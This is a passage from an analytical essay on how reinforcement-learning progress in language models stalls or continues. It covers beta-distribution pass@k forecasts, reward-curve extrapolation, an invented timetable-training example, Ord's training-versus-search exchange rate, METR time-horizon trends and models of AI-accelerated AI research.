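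Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success rates. They assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two settings, α and β. They choose the settings that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then predict

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The unsolved share then falls roughly as *k*^(−α). They also spend most of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, because easy ones say little about large *k*. With a total budget of 10,000 samples, their forecasts came much closer than earlier methods to the results of 10,000 samples per problem.

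When α is 1 or less, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, because a few problems need an extremely large number. A lab should then plan around the share of problems it can solve within a budget rather than that average. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that no problem is impossible, so the fit cannot distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-billion success rate from an impossible one.

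### What early reward curves predict

Several groups have tried to predict where reinforcement learning will level off. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve,

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *C* is training compute, *R*₀ the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and *B* the steepness. They trained an 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours on mathematics and fitted the curve to the first half. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same half predicted 1.0, a perfect score. Three repeated runs of the recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another.

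The forecast covered new problems from the same collection as the training problems. It needed half the run and a stable training method. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers hit the length limit. In some other runs, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the collection kept rising.

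Short runs cannot show where the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps of two runs, and the two fits were almost identical over that range. When they extended the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute, the model trained on mathematics kept to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and programming leveled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but not for programming and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the ceiling from its formula because most of its runs ended before the curve bent.

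*Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results from four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The models improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and the paper proposes a formula for when the plateau begins, so that developers can stop training there. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports estimating final mathematics results from early training. Neither result helps a developer decide whether a plateau is permanent. ProRL's plateau at 3,000 steps, for example, ended when Liu and colleagues sampled more answers per problem.

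The broadest test is in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 682 real training runs by other people and had forecasters predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. A score of 0 means no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On reinforcement learning rewards, the best method that only extrapolated the curve scored 0.13, while the best language model, Claude Opus 5, which also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.43. Both scored about 0.6 to 0.7 on smooth loss curves.

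Predicting failure was harder. The best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the runs that later failed when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The forecasts were no better for choosing which reinforcement learning runs to continue than simply continuing the runs that were already ahead. A lab can reasonably trust a fitted reward curve up to about twice the compute already used, provided the kind of problem stays the same and the recipe is stable.

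### An invented example

In this invented example, a lab wants a language model to build school timetables. The lab's customers need timetables with 20 lessons, and a verifier checks each answer.

The lab first writes a program that fills in only forced slots. It completes 90% of the 8-lesson puzzles but only 25% of the 14-lesson ones. The mutual information between a lesson's slot and its listed constraints is 0.30 nats, compared with 0.02 after shuffling. In 44 of 50 samples, the untrained model places lessons and checks for clashes. The task passes, with some doubt about the larger puzzles.

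After one round of training, the lab compares the number of attempts per correct answer.

| Lessons | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 10,240 |
| After one round | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 41 | about 1,100 |

Adding two lessons now triples the number of attempts needed instead of quadrupling it, so the slope has fallen. But 20 lessons would still take about 1,100 attempts.

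The lab then tries 200 of the 14-lesson puzzles 32 times each, and 124 remain unsolved. A beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 20 fits the counts. It predicts that 14% of the puzzles will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts and 4% after 10,000. It also implies that 74% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so GRPO would learn nothing from them.

The lab trains for two more rounds. It tests the policy with one attempt and the search with 16 attempts on 4,000 new puzzles of 8 to 14 lessons.

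| Round | Policy before | Search before | Policy after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 33% | 61% | 35% | 7% |

With 4,000 puzzles, a change between rounds has a standard error of about one point, so the drop in round 3 is real. The verifier checked every answer and the model wrote all of them freely, which rules out a misleading win rate or training loss. The search is still at least 26 points ahead of the policy, so the policy can still learn from it. The policy scores 68% on puzzles it has trained on and 35% on new ones, which points to a coverage loss.

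The lab cancels the planned fourth round on the old puzzles. It generates 50,000 new ones, spread evenly across the sizes, and runs one round with a tenth of the full budget. It decides in advance to continue only if this round closes at least 20% of the gap and lowers the cost factor below three. Otherwise, it will sell the current model, with 16 attempts and the verifier, for timetables of up to 12 lessons and leave larger ones to an ordinary solver.

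### False alarms

#### Delayed generalization

A model can make almost no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B programming puzzles in a newly invented language. The untrained model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and plain GRPO made no progress. Rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passed helped at first, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps. Sun and colleagues used that reward as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the rate climbed rapidly to nearly 100%.

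Most of the tests in this section would have classified this as a stall. But each step used 768 programs, so a success rate just under 1% still gave up to seven correct programs per step. A developer who sees a flat curve should count the successes, and how many different problems they come from, before stopping the run. If these numbers are growing, waiting is reasonable. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles suited to partial credit, and nobody knows how many plateaus end this way.

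#### A better curriculum

A plateau may also come from a gap in the difficulty of the training problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the training set included every length in a range, the model learned them steadily from short to long. When it included only a few widely spaced lengths, performance on the longer ones either stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved. They also proved, for a very small transformer, that short problems supply the training signal until slightly longer ones become learnable, and that a large gap delays this shift. Testing the ladder of sizes before training can reveal such a gap as a sharp drop in success rate between neighboring sizes.

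#### A larger model or a software fault

Khatri and colleagues also used the same recipe to train a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which passed the 8-billion-weight model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. More pretraining had a similar effect in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, which used language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights. Models that had seen more games before reinforcement learning started higher and improved faster. But for the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, so the rarer solutions came mainly from pretraining. Before declaring a stall, a lab can run the same ladder with two model sizes and compare the slopes. The low cryptarithm scores of very different models suggest that a larger model doesn't always help.

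Rounding can also cause the plateau. The programs that generate answers and those that train the model calculate token probabilities slightly differently. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the last step with more digits, the predicted ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

#### A newly found algorithm

None of these tests can predict when someone will find a better algorithm. They measure how much compute the developer's best current search needs, and a discovery like the attack on HAWK can suddenly reduce that amount.

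On a smaller scale, training sometimes produces such changes by itself. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen3-14B both before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the strategies used. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the untrained model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's programs used binary search, which is much faster on long inputs. The untrained model might also have used binary search with more than 16 attempts.

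## What stalls mean for forecasts of AI progress

Suppose a model can solve a hard programming task, but only with so much reasoning that each solution costs thousands of dollars. A forecast of how the next model will do on the task depends on whether training can cheaply move the results of that search into the weights. If it can, the next model will need only a short answer, and its own search will start from there and reach harder tasks. If the training step stalls, the next model will need about as much search as this one did. Few people will then be able to afford to use the ability, and it will supply little training data for harder tasks.

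### Ord's exchange rate between training and search

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One panel plots the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses while answering, mostly to produce a longer chain of thought. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and spanning a factor of about 100. A chart from the launch of o3, a later model, covers a wider range of training compute on another version of AIME.

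| What increased | Increase in compute | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100-fold | about 20% | about 80% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | about 33% | about 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | about 26% | 88% |

On the o1 chart, the training line rises about half as steeply as the inference line. Getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one. More generally, replacing a *k*-fold longer search takes about *k*² times as much reinforcement learning.

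The 10,000 is a round figure. Extending the second row of the table to a 60-point rise gives about 4,300-fold, and extending the third gives about 7,400-fold. Small misreadings of the chart change the result a lot because the slope is in an exponent. If o1's training line actually rose from 30% to 70%, for example, the figure would be 1,000.

Ord checks the ratio against later models. o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the square rule predicts. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord infers GPT-5's training compute from the same pattern the comparison is meant to confirm.

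At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a hundredfold increase in search can be replaced with only about fifty times more training compute. Ord links the poor exchange rate between training and search in language models to how little information reinforcement learning provides, which per unit of compute is less than a ten-thousandth of what a model gets from predicting the next token of ordinary text.

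A full GPT generation, such as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, uses about 100 times more pretraining compute. Citing Jones and the research group Epoch AI, Ord estimates that matching it would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, and he squares that to get a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Using only the Hex rate would give 225-fold for inference and about 50,000-fold for reinforcement learning. Neither increase in reinforcement learning is feasible once it makes up a large part of the training cost.

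In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning for o1 adds only 1% to the cost of pretraining, and a tenfold increase for o3 raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. This is cheap compared with tripling the cost of every answer. But in a chart that xAI showed in July 2025, Grok 4's reinforcement learning was as large as its pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. After that, developers would have to get most of their gains from longer reasoning, which they pay for at every use.

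The square rule still allows spending on reinforcement learning to grow. Let *R* be that spending and *I* be spending on inference. If performance depends on *I*√*R*, as the rule implies, the cheapest way to reach any given performance is to set *R* = *I*/2. If customers began spending ten times as much on running a model, its developer could justify spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning. But two thirds of the combined budget would always go to inference.

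### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes much of this. When a model can solve a task with more inference, spending on inference often seems more efficient than spending on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes new tasks possible, but largely by letting the model use longer outputs well. Many of those tasks need more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into one pass through the network.

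The disagreement is over how long the burden lasts. Once a capability exists, the cost of reaching it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, because smaller models learn from the reasoning of larger ones, engineers reduce the arithmetic in each pass, hardware improves, and models learn to reason more briefly. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI that could do it, the price at the tenfold rate would be $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

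One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The total price fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

In that example, the newer model did the same work with about a ninth of the tokens, as we would expect from amortization, but the total price fell only threefold because each token cost nearly three times as much. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute. Cheaper chips can also lower the price without moving any search into the weights, so a forecaster who tracks only prices can't tell whether a drop came from cheaper chips or from amortization.

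Epoch AI gives reasons the decline might slow. Below some size, a network probably can't do general agentic work, however well its developer distills it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities.

The data on reinforcement learning are also thin, according to the reply. The slopes were read off a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a recipe called Scaled RL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If a better recipe doubled the slope of o1's training line, it would be as steep as the inference line, and the 10,000 would become 100. Ord's ratio is therefore a poor basis for a long-range forecast, because an ordinary engineering improvement could eliminate it.

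Ord's worry about cost holds up better because it concerns the price of a new ability on the day it first appears, while the fivefold annual decline that Epoch AI tracks applies to an ability that some model already has. In another post, Ord compared the cost of running successive models on the tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was the best available when it came out, so the figures leave out the later fall in price. The launch price matters most for forecasting when AI will first manage a dangerous task, but the price two years later probably matters more for forecasting AI's effect on jobs.

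### Measurements that would settle it

A lab could settle most of this with two charts. One would plot the score against reinforcement learning compute, with numbers on both axes and a fixed number of tokens per answer, so that longer reasoning could not explain a rise in the score. The other would show how many tokens and arithmetic operations successive models use per correct answer on a fixed set of unpublished problems, separately for each kind of task. Ord notes that labs often treat training curves for their best models as confidential.

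In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts each next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

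This counts against one of Ord's premises, that pretraining had stalled and progress now depended on reinforcement learning and inference. Base models have been improving at an increasing rate, and they make predictions without search. But the curve is not evidence for or against the 10,000, because OpenAI measured the models before reinforcement learning began.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, the estimated speed-up ranges from four- to tenfold depending on how METR fits the trend. Two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than METR's reports. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and progress there can raise benchmark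 scores while loss hardly moves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point the day before, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

If the METR researchers are right, a capability index combines the quality of each step with the ability to make use of many steps. Ord argues that reinforcement learning has mostly raised the ability to use many steps. Kaplan's remark is consistent with this, although loss on ordinary text is a crude measure of how well a model reasons in a single step.

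Forecasts also depend on how far a model can search beyond what it practiced. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates methods that keep improving only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in training from methods that keep improving past it. Tillman calls the latter compute extrapolation, and thinks it is recent and likely to improve as models manage their context better and work in larger teams. MuZero already showed both patterns, since longer searches kept helping in Go but not in Atari. Compute extrapolation helps expert iteration because searches longer than those used in training can still produce better data for training the next policy. It also means that a lab can reach an ability by using a lot of compute per task well before any model has that ability with little compute.

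### A fast average with slow parts

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the time-horizon plot that METR updated in November shows some abilities still growing exponentially, not stalling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, or about sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year.

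The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The January suite had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

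The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. METR's January figures put GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's at an hour, so much of the growth between those two models was in the easier range.

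Benchmark horizons also don't carry over directly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds the gap growing. Some gap is expected because real work includes tasks that nobody selected for being easy to score.

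An average can also hide a stall almost completely. Suppose an index averages the logarithm of progress over ten classes of task. Eight improve tenfold a year and two don't improve at all. The index still rises more than sixfold a year, and its doubling time is 4.5 months, compared with 3.6 months for the eight classes that improve. METR's own estimates have moved by more than this difference depending on the choice of starting year. Plotting the stalled classes separately, using the kind of early tests described in the previous section, would make them easy to see. METR's long tasks lean toward software, where programs can check the answer and search has the best chance of producing training data.

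#### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

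In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. Perhaps Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, and its progress then sped up as OpenAI's already had. Epoch AI's index shows progress at the frontier speeding up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nearly all of that came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold a year later, and no lab sped up twice.

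The two readings lead to different forecasts. A switch to large-scale reinforcement learning changes the slope once, and if Ord is right, the new slope gets expensive to maintain. Help from AI researchers can compound. Given METR's doubts about late 2025, nostalgebraist could still be right about how the acceleration began. METR saw evidence about why it continues that nostalgebraist did not see and outsiders can't check.

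### Research with and without a checkable result

Only some tasks in AI research have checkable results. For example, an agent trying to lower the rate at which a small model gives false answers on a fixed test can try a method, measure the rate again and keep what works. This search with a verifier produces successful attempts that can be used for training, and methods that can be reused without further search.

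Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

METR's November tests included work that calls for this kind of judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

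The obvious explanation is that research proposals lack a good verifier. Sampling fifty proposals helps only if something can pick out the best, and the only full test of a proposal is to carry it out, which may take months. Experts can judge proposals instead, but they are slow and don't always agree. Search therefore produces little improvement to distill into the weights. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the resulting division of labor, in which the company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

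### Where search cost enters a feedback loop

Forecasts of very fast progress depend on a loop in which AI improves the software that trains the next AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping. Overall progress comes from more compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if the share was one half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

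Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so that output grows with the square root of each. With compute fixed, labor therefore has to speed up four- to ninefold to double or triple output. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the estimate to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

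The same assumptions give a simple model of the loop. Let *A* be the factor by which better software has multiplied the lab's compute, *L* the research labor and *E* the compute for experiments. With a constant *k*, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find,

growth rate of *A* = *k* · √(*L* · *E*) / *A*^β.

Now let AI agents do all the labor on a fixed number of chips, *H*, and keep *E* fixed too. If a unit of research work takes *S* units of search,

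*L* = *A* · *H* / *S*.

A large but constant *S* slows the loop by a fixed factor and doesn't change its shape. But if harder ideas also need deeper searches, *S* rises as software improves, say as *A*^σ. Then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^((1 − σ)/2 − β).

A positive exponent means each improvement speeds up the next, while a negative one means progress slows even though the agents keep getting better. The table uses an invented β of 0.3.

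| σ, growth of search cost | Exponent | Pace after software improves 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 times the starting pace |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 times |

At the dividing line, σ = 0.4, search cost per unit of research rises by about a third each time software doubles in efficiency. That is a modest increase, so a forecast of runaway progress depends heavily on amortization keeping σ low. This matches the earlier model of a stall, where only a lower cost multiplier, not a one-time saving, changed the pace.

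Poor judgment also increases the number of experiments a search needs. If one research idea in fifty works, a lab that can't tell good ideas from bad has to run about fifty experiments for each success. With a judge who throws out four fifths of the bad ideas and keeps the good ones, it runs about eleven. A lab can make up for poor judgment by running more experiments, but this uses more experiment compute, which the model holds fixed. If people do the judging instead, and it takes up a tenth of a researcher's time, labor can't speed up more than tenfold however fast the agents become. Cotra's estimate is already at that limit, so either judgment takes less time than this or the agents are helping with it.

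Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers another drag on the loop, which is that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. In an example with made-up numbers, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Some past software progress may have depended on growing compute, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not get that part. Davidson expects the effect to be small, guessing that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between measurements, and asks them to publish the data that would test this.

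Nobody outside the labs can yet assign a value to σ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.
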